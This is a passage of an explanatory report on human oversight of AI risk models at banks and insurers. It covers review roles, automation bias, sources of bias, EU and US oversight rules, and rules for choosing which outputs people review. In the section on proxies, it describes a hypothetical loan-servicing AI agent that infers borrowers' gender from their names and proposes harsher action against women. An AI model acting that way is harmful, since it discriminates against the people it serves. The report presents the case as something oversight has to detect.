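# Human oversight of AI in risk management: reviewing outputs, detecting bias and keeping results reproducible

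## Who checks an AI risk model, and what can go wrong with it

In risk management, human oversight of AI means that people monitor the systems that banks, insurers and similar institutions use to estimate risk, and intervene when one goes wrong. A risk model is a statistical or AI system that estimates a risk, such as the risk that a borrower will default, a card payment is fraudulent or a driver will make a claim. Its output is what it returns for one case, such as a score, a flag, a recommendation or a drafted text. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Under their definition, oversight includes both monitoring and intervening, so a person who can watch a system but cannot change what it does is not overseeing it.

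Institutions need people to check AI risk models because an error in a model recurs in every similar case. A flaw in a loan-scoring model affects applicants at every branch on the same day, while a careless loan officer harms only the applicants he or she handles.

### One application, from data to outcome

The worked examples use invented figures for a fictional consumer lender. It receives 10,000 loan applications a month, 7,000 from group A and 3,000 from group B. The groups can differ by any characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, such as sex or ethnicity; people who share such a characteristic form a protected group. The lender's model approves 6,000 applications and declines 4,000. Five reviewers check its outputs. To read every application, each reviewer would have to read 2,000 a month, or about 100 every working day.

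A loan applicant states her income, rent, existing debts and how long she has held her job, and the lender adds a credit bureau's record of how she repaid earlier loans. The model turns these inputs into a score, here a 14 per cent probability that she will default within a year. This is above the lender's threshold of 10 per cent, so its software declines the application and sends her a letter. Had she scored 6 per cent, she would have received the loan, and the lender could have checked the score against her repayments over the next year.

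The model's training data is a file of past loans. Each row records what the lender knew on the day of the application, with a label for whether the borrower later defaulted or repaid. A training program adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels as closely as possible. The model learns which combinations of facts were associated with default in the past, whether or not they caused it.

A risk model can make two kinds of error. The "positive" is the bad event the model is meant to predict, so a false positive is an applicant marked as a likely defaulter who would have repaid. A false negative is an applicant the model passes who then defaults. If the lender lowers its cut-off from 10 to 8 per cent, it avoids some defaults but turns away more good borrowers. Raising the cut-off does the reverse.

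The lender can detect some of these errors much more easily than others. The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026) describes "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. The lender can do this for its 6,000 approved applicants, since it will eventually see which of them default. The other 4,000 have no repayment history with the lender because it never lent to them, so it has to infer how many would have repaid.

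Other risk models work in much the same way. A fraud model scores each payment and holds those above a threshold, and the outcome is known when the customer confirms or disputes the payment. In insurance pricing, the estimate of future claims helps set a premium rather than decide yes or no, and the outcome is the cost of claims over the life of the policy. Claims triage uses a score to send some claims straight to payment and others to an investigator, whose finding is the outcome.

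### The people, and what each can see

*Guideline E-23*, issued by Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), sets out most of the usual roles. It takes effect in May 2027. Its term "model reviewer" can be confusing because it refers to the expert who tests a model as a whole, whom many institutions call a validator, while a reviewer in the ordinary sense checks individual outputs. The table lists these two roles separately and notes what each person usually cannot see from their position.

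| Person | Work | Sees | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Chooses the data and method; builds and documents the model | Training data, code, test results | How staff use the scores in daily work |
| Business user | Relies on outputs to run lending or claims | Customers, complaints, odd results | The assumptions inside the model |
| Reviewer | Checks individual outputs before or after they take effect | One applicant's file and score | The pattern across thousands of other files |
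| Validator | Tests the whole model, independently of its developers | Method, data, results by group and over time | Facts about an applicant that never reached the data |
| Model owner | Coordinates development, deployment and monitoring | Monitoring reports, versions, approved uses | Uses that staff have not reported |
| Internal auditor | Judges whether everyone else's controls work | Policies, records, samples of finished checks | Errors that nobody recorded |
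| Accountable executive | Answers for the model to the board | Summaries and escalated problems | Whatever the summaries leave out |

Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, in which a person corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies results in bulk over days or weeks and has the system retrained or redesigned. They also include compliance oversight, the enforcement of regulations and contracts. Fairness between groups has to be checked in bulk. A reviewer, who sees one file at a time, could handle 100 files a day with great care and still not notice that group B fares worse. A validator can see all 10,000 rows, but none of them contains the employer's letter that explains why one applicant's income dipped in March.

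Business users know less about the method than either, but they are often the first to find a result strange. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, managers should question a model's methods or assumptions when its results surprise them. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts with the competence, independence and standing to get a model changed.

Many institutions arrange these people in "three lines", a scheme that the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) restated in July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the division. Managers and operational staff form the first line and own the risk day to day. At the lender, these are the business users, the reviewers, the model owner and usually the developers. Specialist risk functions, normally including the validator, form the second line,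 which monitors and challenges the first. The IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026) describe internal audit as the independent third line. Auditors give assurance about the work of the other two lines without taking management decisions, and they report to the board so that managers cannot easily silence them.

The scheme keeps people from reviewing their own work, but assigning someone a role does not show that they do it well. According to the Federal Reserve guidance, the quality of validation likewise depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the risk department is structured.

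### In the loop, on the loop

A person's place in the process matters as much as their job title. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. For the applicant above, the 14 per cent is the prediction, and comparing it with the cut-off produces a recommendation to decline. The recommendation becomes a decision when a person or system adopts it, and sending the letter is the execution.

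With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before anyone uses it. For example, a letter is sent only after a reviewer agrees to it. With a human on the loop, the system sends letters automatically while a reviewer monitors it and pulls out cases that look wrong. Approving every case gives tighter control, but Darapaneni and colleagues warn that it turns into rubber-stamping when volumes are high. Monitoring copes better with high volumes, but it depends on the reviewer's attention, which fades over time.

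Reviewers rubber-stamp AI outputs partly for lack of time and partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output even when available evidence contradicts it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, argues in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation and frequently followed the tool, though this alone doesn't prove bias, since the tool may often have been right. The EDPS advises institutions whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to design their safeguards as though the system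 were deciding alone.

Reviewers can also trust a model too little. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), describes decision-makers who reject a system's suggestions on principle, and notes that human intervention can make results worse. *Human oversight of AI*, an article by oversight researchers in In-Mind, illustrates the underlying difficulty with invented figures. If a diagnostic tool is right in 90 per cent of cases and doctors are right in 80 per cent, the doctors may struggle to tell its good answers from its bad ones. A loan reviewer who sees only the model's own inputs is in much the same position, and would be better able to judge its output if they could get more information by telephoning the applicant.

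### Four faults

An overseer may be looking for any of four faults, and a check that catches one can be useless against another.

The simplest failure is a wrong output in one case. A clerk enters a monthly income as an annual one, or a credit bureau merges the records of two people with the same name, and the score is wrong even though the model works as its developers intended. A reviewer with the file open has the best chance of spotting this. The EDPS cautions against assuming that a system will refer difficult cases to a person. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may have no way to refer a case unless someone builds one, such as an alert whenever declared income conflicts with the income on record.

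A pattern that disadvantages a protected group is harder to see, because each decision in it may look defensible. It appears only when someone compares the decisions across groups. A gap in approval rates is a reason to investigate but isn't conclusive, since the groups may also differ in debts or income.

A model can also stop matching the conditions it is used in, a problem called drift. The incoming data may change, as when the lender advertises on a new website and attracts younger applicants than those in its training data. The same data can also come to mean something different, as when a rise in interest rates makes a once comfortable level of debt dangerous. OSFI expects institutions to track changes in inputs, usage, performance and whatever the model describes. A lender can see a shift in its applicants within weeks, but confirming a shift in how they repay takes far longer because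 a label that means "defaulted within a year" takes a year to complete.

Finally, people may use a sound model for the wrong purpose. According to the Federal Reserve guidance, even an accurate model carries high risk "if it is misapplied or misused". Suppose the lender's collections team uses the application score to decide which late payers to phone. The score reflects only the borrower's position on the day she applied, and nobody has tested it for this use. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a system in India that failed outside the conditions it was designed for. Engineers had designed biometric authentication in controlled conditions, and ration shops then used it to check who could collect subsidised food. Surveys in two states reported failures in roughly a tenth to a third of transactions, concentrated among the elderly, the disabled and manual labourers with worn fingerprints.

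One fault can produce another. If the new website brings in more applicants from group B, and the training file contains few people like them, drift will show up as a gap between groups.

### How bias gets into a model

Developers rarely put a protected characteristic into a credit model on purpose. Bias usually enters in other ways, and the remedy depends on how it entered.

*Data* can be accurate and still reflect past unfairness. Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on ten years of its own hiring records. As Darapaneni and colleagues recount, the word "women's" on a résumé came to count against the candidate, because the people Amazon had hired were mostly men. More of the same records would not have helped, but more records do help when a group is missing or underrepresented. In a 2018 test of commercial face classifiers, error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned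 women, compared with 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

A model can also become more accurate for one group because that group is larger. At the illustrative lender, one extra percentage point of accuracy removes 70 errors a month for group A and 30 for group B. If the training data has the same mix of groups and the training program counts only total errors, improving accuracy for group A reduces that total more than an equal improvement for group B.

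*Labels* record what some person or institution did, which may differ from what happened. Re-arrest, the usual label in models of reoffending, depends on where police look as well as on who offends. An insurer has the same problem if its fraud label comes from its own investigators, because a district they visit often will show more proven fraud than one they ignore, even if the true rates are equal.

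A poor *choice of target*, the quantity the model predicts, can do damage even when every label is correct. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a 2019 health-care case in which the cost of care was used as a proxy for the need for care. If a group has received less treatment than it needed, its costs are low, and the model will rank its members as healthier than they are. Ordinary validation misses this because it tests only whether the model predicts cost well, which it does. A lender faces a similar choice between predicting missed payments and predicting loans that are never repaid. Seasonal workers may miss payments in winter and clear the whole debt by summer, so only the first target counts them as failures.

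*Proxies* are variables that stand in for a protected characteristic. They remain in the data after the characteristic is deleted. Amazon's staff removed the gendered terms, but the model found other traces of sex in the résumés, and the company abandoned the project. In lending, an address can carry information about ethnicity. Newer systems can also infer a characteristic that was never recorded. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine an AI agent that services loans for a company with no record of its customers' gender. While drafting reminders, the agent infers from names that some borrowers are probably women, and it proposes harsher action against them more often than against other borrowers with the same repayment risk. An overseer who only checked the database for a gender field would miss this bias.

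A lender's decisions shape its future training data. Applicants it declines leave no repayment record, so if the model wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant, the data will contain few cases that could correct the mistake when developers retrain it. The lender can collect that evidence by approving a small random sample of applicants who fall just short of the cut-off, though this will lead to some extra defaults.

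## What law and supervisors require of human oversight

European law lists powers that the people overseeing some AI systems must have, while American bank supervisors offer principles that they do not enforce. Three European laws matter most to a lender. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, governs the design and use of systems that it classes as high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, lets loan applicants ask for a person to review their case. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and a third supervisor revised their guidance on models in April 2026. The OCC followed in November with a framework for its own examiners.

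| Rule | Whom it addresses | Enforceable? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes, with penalties that member states set | 2 December 2027 for credit and insurance uses |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers, the organisations that use those systems | Yes, in the same way | 2 December 2027 for credit and insurance uses |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Any organisation that decides how to use personal data | Yes, through data protection authorities and courts | May 2018 |
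| Consumer credit directive, Article 18 | Consumer lenders, through national law | Yes, under national law | 20 November 2026 |
| US guidance on model risk | Banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | No, but supervisors can still act on unsafe practices | 17 April 2026 |
| OCC framework | The OCC's examiners | No | 4 November 2026 |

### The powers an overseer must have

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name. A lender that builds its own scoring model is therefore both provider and deployer and has to meet both sets of duties.

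*Article 14*, as reproduced by the European Commission and current to 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. These risks do not include the lender's own losses, so a team that caught every likely defaulter but never noticed that the model mistreated group B would not have achieved the article's purpose.

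Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. A provider can build them into the software, for example as a screen showing which facts raised the score. It can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a telephone call before certain refusals.

Article 14(4) then lists, in five clauses, what the overseers must be able to do. Each is summarized here with what it would require at the illustrative lender.

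| Power | Clause | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | (a) know the system's capacities and limits; (c) interpret its output correctly | The reviewer knows that a 14 per cent score means most such applicants would repay, and knows which facts the model never receives |
| Notice | (a) detect anomalies and unexpected performance; (b) stay aware of automation bias | Somebody sees weekly figures for all applications as well as single files |
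| Disregard | (d) decide not to use the system, or set its output aside | The reviewer can decide an application from the documents alone |
| Reverse | (d) override or reverse an output | The software lets the reviewer turn a decline into an approval, even after the letter has gone out |
| Stop | (e) interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | A named person can halt automatic letters, and waiting applications have somewhere to go |

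Clause (b) requires only that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on the system. A training session might achieve that, but a tired reviewer who knows about automation bias may still over-rely on the system by the ninetieth score of the day.

Giving staff the power to stop the model takes more than a button. The lender receives about 500 applications every working day. Suppose each of its five reviewers can decide 20 a day without a score. If the lender switches the model off, they can decide only 100 a day, so the backlog grows by 400 a day and reaches 2,000 within a working week. A person who knows this will hesitate to press the button. For a lender, a "safe state" therefore has to include a plan for working without the model, such as an older scorecard held in reserve or a notice to applicants that decisions will take longer.

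Article 14 requires two people to confirm an output in only one situation, when a system has identified someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, so the requirement does not cover a declined loan.

Giving people controls achieves little if they lack the authority to use them. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. A competent reviewer may still have little authority, for example if she needs a manager's signature to approve an applicant whom the model declined but not to agree with the model. Support presumably includes time, and a reviewer with 100 files in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each.

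Deployers must also monitor the system and tell the people it affects that they are subject to it. If deployers have reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Banks and insurers that comply with the governance rules in EU financial services law count as having met the monitoring duty, but not the duty to appoint competent people.

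### Which systems the AI Act covers, and when

The Act classes a system as high-risk according to its use. The high-risk list, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, except those that detect financial fraud. It also includes systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

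The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. A score that supports a decision on a consumer loan or mortgage is high-risk, even if a credit agency computes it and a separate lender uses it. A system that estimates a life insurance applicant's chance of dying within a given period is also high-risk, as is one that predicts a group's medical costs and sets its premium. The Commission excludes tools that only value collateral, and systems that monitor existing loans for signs of distress for the lender's internal prudential purposes. It also excludes claims management in health insurance, reasoning that checking whether a claim is valid differs from assessing risk or setting a price.

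The Act therefore covers only part of risk management. It applies to loan scoring but not to card-fraud detection, car insurance pricing or an insurer's claims triage, although a customer whose payment is wrongly held may suffer as much as one whose loan is wrongly declined. In its examples, the Commission is stricter with public bodies. It classes a system that flags sickness-benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk, even though a case handler takes over each flagged application.

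These duties were due to apply in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the credit and insurance uses above. The legislators' reason was that technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Under the same regulation, systems already in service when the Act's duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private lender that launched a scoring model in 2026 and left its design unchanged might never come under Articles 14 and 26. Much will depend on whether authorities treat retraining the same model on newer loans as a significant change.

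The legislators also relaxed a general training duty. Providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff are sufficiently literate in AI, but they must take measures to support the development of that literacy. For high-risk systems, Article 26 still sets the stricter standard of "necessary" competence.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to lenders, however old their models are. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and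 contest the decision.

The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, because an organisation could have an employee sign each decision and say that a person had made it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed a related loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it weighted them. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

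The Court rejected that last point and found that Article 22 applied to the agency because its scoring met three conditions. First, there must be a "decision", which the judges read broadly enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness as a probability. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. Third, the effect must be significant. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer's application in almost all cases when the score was low.

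The Court concluded that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. It was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain its method to the applicant, and the bank could not do so because it generally doesn't know the method.

The ruling made such scoring unlawful in principle unless one of the three exceptions applies, and the prohibition applies even if the person affected does not object. The Court left the German judges to decide whether German law provided a valid exception. It did not set a percentage above which reliance on a score counts as strong.

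A lender that scores its own applicants is in a different position, since it controls both the score and the refusal. But it would be unwise to rely on a reviewer's signature alone. If its reviewers changed 20 of the model's 4,000 declines in a month, or 0.5 per cent, the low rate wouldn't prove rubber-stamping, since the model might have been right nearly every time. The lender would still need evidence that the reviewers had considered the other 3,980, such as records of the documents they opened or the applicants they telephoned.

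Article 18 of the consumer credit directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person took the final decision, so it avoids arguments over whether the decision was "solely" automated. The applicant can then request human intervention, which the directive defines as the right to receive a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own point of view, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that turns her down must tell her about the automated processing and how to contest the result.

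This kind of review is also more manageable than approving every output. If one in twenty of the lender's 4,000 declined applicants asked for a review, its five reviewers would handle 200 reviews a month, or 40 each, compared with 2,000 each if they read every application. The applicant could also tell them something new, such as why her income dipped in March. However, people have to ask for a review, and those who do may not be the ones the model treated worst. Article 18 also does not specify what training or authority the reviewer must have. Article 26 of the AI Act will fill that gap for the systems it covers.

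The European Union gave member states until 20 November 2025 to adopt national laws under the directive, which were to apply a year later. Not all were ready, and in October 2026 the Commission gave Spain two months to adapt its rules, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026).

### American guidance and the OCC's framework

American supervisors treat oversight mainly as a way to manage risk to the bank. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), guidance issued in April 2026 replaced a 2011 text known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the new guidance jointly, and it is called SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance to examiners on credit-scoring models.

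The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from using a model. Under that definition, wrongly declining creditworthy people in group B might seem a minor problem if it lost little business, though anti-discrimination law would still apply. The guidance focuses on the model as a whole, which experts should validate, monitor and subject to effective challenge. It has no rule about who must approve an individual loan.

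The supervisors say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance. According to a footnote in the Federal Reserve text, they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. For example, they could act against a bank that skipped validation if the omission amounted to an unsafe practice.

The guidance also leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. The supervisors call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and expect banks to work out suitable controls under their existing governance. The guidance would therefore apply to a conventional scoring model but not to a generative system that drafts letters to declined applicants. In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including these systems,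 "in the near future".

The OCC addressed generative and agentic systems more directly in its November framework. Following an executive order, the OCC uses the term "super intelligence" for AI. The term covers the technologies that US law already called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so it includes systems that don't surpass human ability. The OCC used AI to help prepare the document, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

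Examiners may use the OCC's framework to decide what to look at, but the agency doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably read it closely anyway. Morrison Foerster told clients in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework offers insight into what examiners may consider.

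It treats human oversight more practically than the April guidance does. It describes a person on the loop as someone with "authority and practical ability to intervene". According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the right level of human involvement may depend on factors such as the potential consequences of a failure, the system's autonomy, how easily the bank can reverse an action, and the volume of cases.

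What a system is allowed to do matters more than its technical sophistication. The OCC says a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

Two hypothetical agents at the lender illustrate these factors. An agent that pays out approved loans can do harm that is hard to undo, because a fraudster may move the money within minutes. That is a reason to have a person approve large payments in advance. An agent that sends decline letters acts with just as much autonomy, but the lender can reopen a declined application, so monitoring and later review may be enough. A reversible decision can still have serious consequences, however, because an applicant could lose the home she was trying to buy during the delay.

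The factors can also conflict. Serious consequences are a reason to have a person approve each case, but a large volume makes that approval superficial. A bank in that situation may have to reduce the volume the system handles or hire more reviewers, rather than simply choose between "in" and "on" the loop.

### The objection that people cannot do it

All these rules assume that people can provide the oversight required. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do what such policies require. He also argued that the policies legitimise faulty and controversial tools, because an agency can offer human oversight as reassurance without fixing the tool or asking whether it should use one at all.

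Green wrote about governments, but his argument also applies to lending. If validators find that the lender's model performs poorly for seasonal workers, the lender could repair the model or stop using it for those applicants. It could also keep the model and tell its reviewers to be careful with these applicants, which costs less and looks responsible. If the reviewers then miss most of the errors, the applicants are no better off, and the lender can blame the reviewers.

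Financial regulators have also questioned whether a human in the loop is enough to manage the risks of generative AI. In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, warned that overseeing individual outputs is inadequate, according to Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They want institutions to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as they would have done before they used AI.

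Checking single outputs can fail when the output is drafted text. If an AI system summarises a 60-page claims file in one page, a reviewer can check that the page is clear and plausible. But she has to read the file to find out whether the summary omitted a crucial medical report, and then the summary has saved her little time. A wrong income figure on a loan application is much easier to catch, because she can compare it with a payslip.

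The best reply to Green is that a law can require effective oversight and make institutions prove that theirs works. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight is effective. With a checklist, the lender would pass if it had a stop button and training certificates. In an experiment, it might have to give its reviewers files with known errors and count how many errors they caught. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, which supports the tougher test, but it sets no minimum success rate. Green himself wanted agencies to show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it.

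The reply is more convincing for some of the five powers than for others. An applicant who disputes a merged credit record needs somebody who can disregard the score, and improving the model's average accuracy will not help her. The power to stop a failing system is worth having even if reviewers are poor at judging individual scores. Green's objection is strongest where an institution treats hurried approval of thousands of outputs as its main protection. Articles 14 and 26 do not clearly rule that out, so much depends on how strictly authorities test compliance.

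Accountability for the whole process would make that kind of oversight harder to defend. Suppose applicants from group B complain. If the lender's only duty is to have people check outputs, it can show 10,000 signatures a month. An executive who answers for the process would have to explain why each reviewer had five minutes per file, whether anyone compared the groups, and why the lender kept using the model after its validators found a weakness. She depends on summaries, so she would also need to commission tests of her own controls. Unlike the reviewers, she could slow the process, pay for more staff or withdraw the model.

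## Choosing which outputs a person reviews

A proper review of a loan file takes about 20 minutes at the illustrative lender. Each of its five reviewers can spend six hours a day on reviews, 20 days a month, so together they can review 1,800 of the 10,000 monthly applications. Reviewing them all would take 28 reviewers.

Work also arrives unevenly. The five can handle 90 files a day, but a rule that selects 90 a day on average will select more on many days. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, used records of past transactions to test ways of dividing fraud decisions between software and analysts. In a stream of European card payments, analysts had to review 46 per cent of payments on average. They had to review more than half in 41 per cent of the simulated hours, so a manager who staffed for the average would often have been short of people.

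### Rules for selecting files

The lender can select files by what is at stake, such as every loan above a certain size or every decision it could not later undo. Errors in these files do the most harm, but decisions on large loans aren't necessarily more likely to be wrong than decisions on small ones. Reviewers may therefore spend most of their time confirming sound decisions.

Reviewing every adverse decision protects applicants from wrongful refusals, but the model declines 4,000 applications a month, more than twice what the reviewers can handle. The rule also does not cover wrong approvals, which can leave people with debts they cannot repay.

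Other rules select outputs that show signs of being wrong. The lender approves an applicant who scores 9.8 per cent and declines one who scores 10.2 per cent, though the model barely distinguishes between them, so wrong decisions are probably more common near the cut-off. But a reviewer who reads only the files near the cut-off will miss an applicant whose score is 40 per cent only because a credit bureau mixed up her records with someone else's.

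A low-confidence rule selects outputs for review based on how reliable the score itself is. A score of 14 per cent is less reliable if the training data included a dozen similar borrowers than if it included thousands. Language models can also attach a probability to each answer, and an institution can have a person review every answer whose probability is below a set threshold. How well this works depends on technical details that managers may never see.

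In *Beyond accuracy*, a study of AI assurance in public services, Yorke (2026) had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. The model did this under eight configurations, which differed in details such as the instructions and the form of the answer. All eight matched human coders on 68 to 70 per cent of questions. Yorke then applied the same hypothetical review rule to each, flagging any answer with an extracted probability below 0.99. The rule flagged 36.0 per cent of answers under the default configuration. Across all eight, the share ranged from 0.9 per cent, when the model reasoned step by step first, to 41.0 per cent. With 10,000 files a month, a person would have between 90 and 4,100 to review, depending on the configuration.

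Under the default configuration the rule was useful, because 83.6 per cent of the answers it did not flag were right, compared with 69.6 per cent of all answers. Under step-by-step reasoning it made almost no difference. This may be because the program read the probability at a point that could come before the final answer, and so may not have measured confidence in that answer. An institution could easily make the same mistake, and it should recount its flagged cases whenever it changes a prompt or a model version. No reviewers took part in the study, so it is unknown how many errors they would have caught.

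A rule for unusual inputs picks out files unlike those in the training data, such as one from an applicant who earns money in three currencies. It can give early warning of drift. But an unusual application doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong decision, and people in uncommon circumstances would wait longer for an answer. That delay could itself disadvantage a protected group.

The lender could also run a second model and review the files on which the two disagree. This misses mistakes that both models make, and models trained on the same loans often make the same ones. In Yorke's experiment, all eight configurations gave the same answer on 191 questions where the human coders had given a different one. A reviewer who checked only the questions on which the configurations disagreed would have missed all 191, which were more than half of the default configuration's mismatches with the coders.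 The coders may have been wrong about some of the 191, and two separately built models should be more independent than eight versions of one.

At the rate assumed earlier, reviewing customer appeals would take up a ninth of the lender's capacity, and the law may require these reviews. Appeals reveal little about wrong approvals, because few customers would appeal a decision to give them a loan.

### Why some reviews must be random

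A random sample gives every file a chance of review, including those where the model is confident and no other rule applies. The other rules may occasionally catch an error the model made with confidence, but they cannot show how many such errors remain.

Suppose the lender draws 300 files at random from the 8,500 that are not close to the cut-off, and careful checking finds ten wrong decisions, a rate of 3.3 per cent. The true rate probably lies between about 2 and 6 per cent, or roughly 150 to 510 wrong decisions a month. Combining several months of samples would narrow this range. If the lender found no errors in the 300 files, it could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of these decisions were wrong.

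Scores cannot replace evidence from random audits. Deng proves that, without an assumed limit on how risk changes over time, the same scores and past outcomes are compatible with an error rate of either zero or 100 per cent among today's automated decisions. In Deng's scheme, a bank automates decisions for a range of scores only while random audits support doing so, after allowing for the age of the audit evidence.

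These audits take up the time of the analysts whom automation is meant to free. In a test on online payments, with results arriving three days late, people reviewed 27.0 per cent of payments in total when 5 per cent were audited. Auditing 10 per cent lowered the total to 23.2 per cent, because the extra evidence justified automating more payments. At 30 per cent, there were so many audits that the total rose to 37.6 per cent.

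Random checks reveal less about refused payments and loans than about approved ones. A real bank often never learns whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, records this for every payment, including those the simulated bank blocks.

### Five hundred wrong decisions

Suppose that 500 of the lender's 10,000 decisions are wrong, meaning that someone who examined all the evidence would reverse them. Of these, 225 are among the 1,500 files nearest the cut-off and 275 are among the other 8,500. Leaving appeals aside, suppose the lender uses its whole review capacity on the 1,500 borderline files and 300 chosen at random from the rest. The random files contain about 10 errors, so the reviewed files contain about 235 of the 500.

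Reviewers will miss some errors and reverse some correct decisions. If they catch 60 per cent of the wrong decisions they review, they fix 141. If they also reverse 4 per cent of the 1,565 correct decisions they review, they create 63 new errors, and the lender ends the month with 422 wrong decisions. The table shows how this total changes with the two rates.

| Errors caught | Correct decisions wrongly reversed | Errors fixed | Errors created | Wrong decisions left |
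|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 188 | 31 | 343 |
| 60% | 4% | 141 | 63 | 422 |
| 30% | 4% | 71 | 63 | 492 |
| 60% | 9% | 141 | 141 | 500 |
| 40% | 8% | 94 | 125 | 531 |

The rate of wrong reversals matters so much because the reviewers see nearly seven correct decisions for every wrong one. If they catch a share *c* of errors and wrongly reverse a share *w* of correct decisions, review improves a group of files only when the group's error rate is above *w* / (*c* + *w*). With *c* at 60 per cent and *w* at 4 per cent, that threshold is 6.25 per cent. The error rate is well above this for the borderline files, at 15 per cent, but below it for the others, at 3.2 per cent.

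This is a reason not to review everything, even if the lender could afford to. Twenty-eight reviewers who performed at these same rates would fix 300 errors and create 380, leaving 580 wrong decisions, 80 more than with no review.

By the same arithmetic, reviewing the random sample would make decisions slightly worse, because reviewers would reverse about 17 decisions and only about 6 of those reversals would correct a real error. The lender needs the sample to measure errors, so it should have a second person examine each file more thoroughly before anyone changes the decision. Otherwise it would harm some applicants and misjudge its error rate.

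### Learning to defer

Some systems compare the model and the reviewer on each file separately. In *learning to defer*, developers train a system to decide which cases go to a person. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard version. For a file *x*, let *y* be the right decision, *h(x)* the model's decision and *m* the reviewer's. The selector *r(x)* is 1 if the file goes to the reviewer and 0 if the model decides. Training aims to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

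(1 − r(x)) · [h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) · [m ≠ y]

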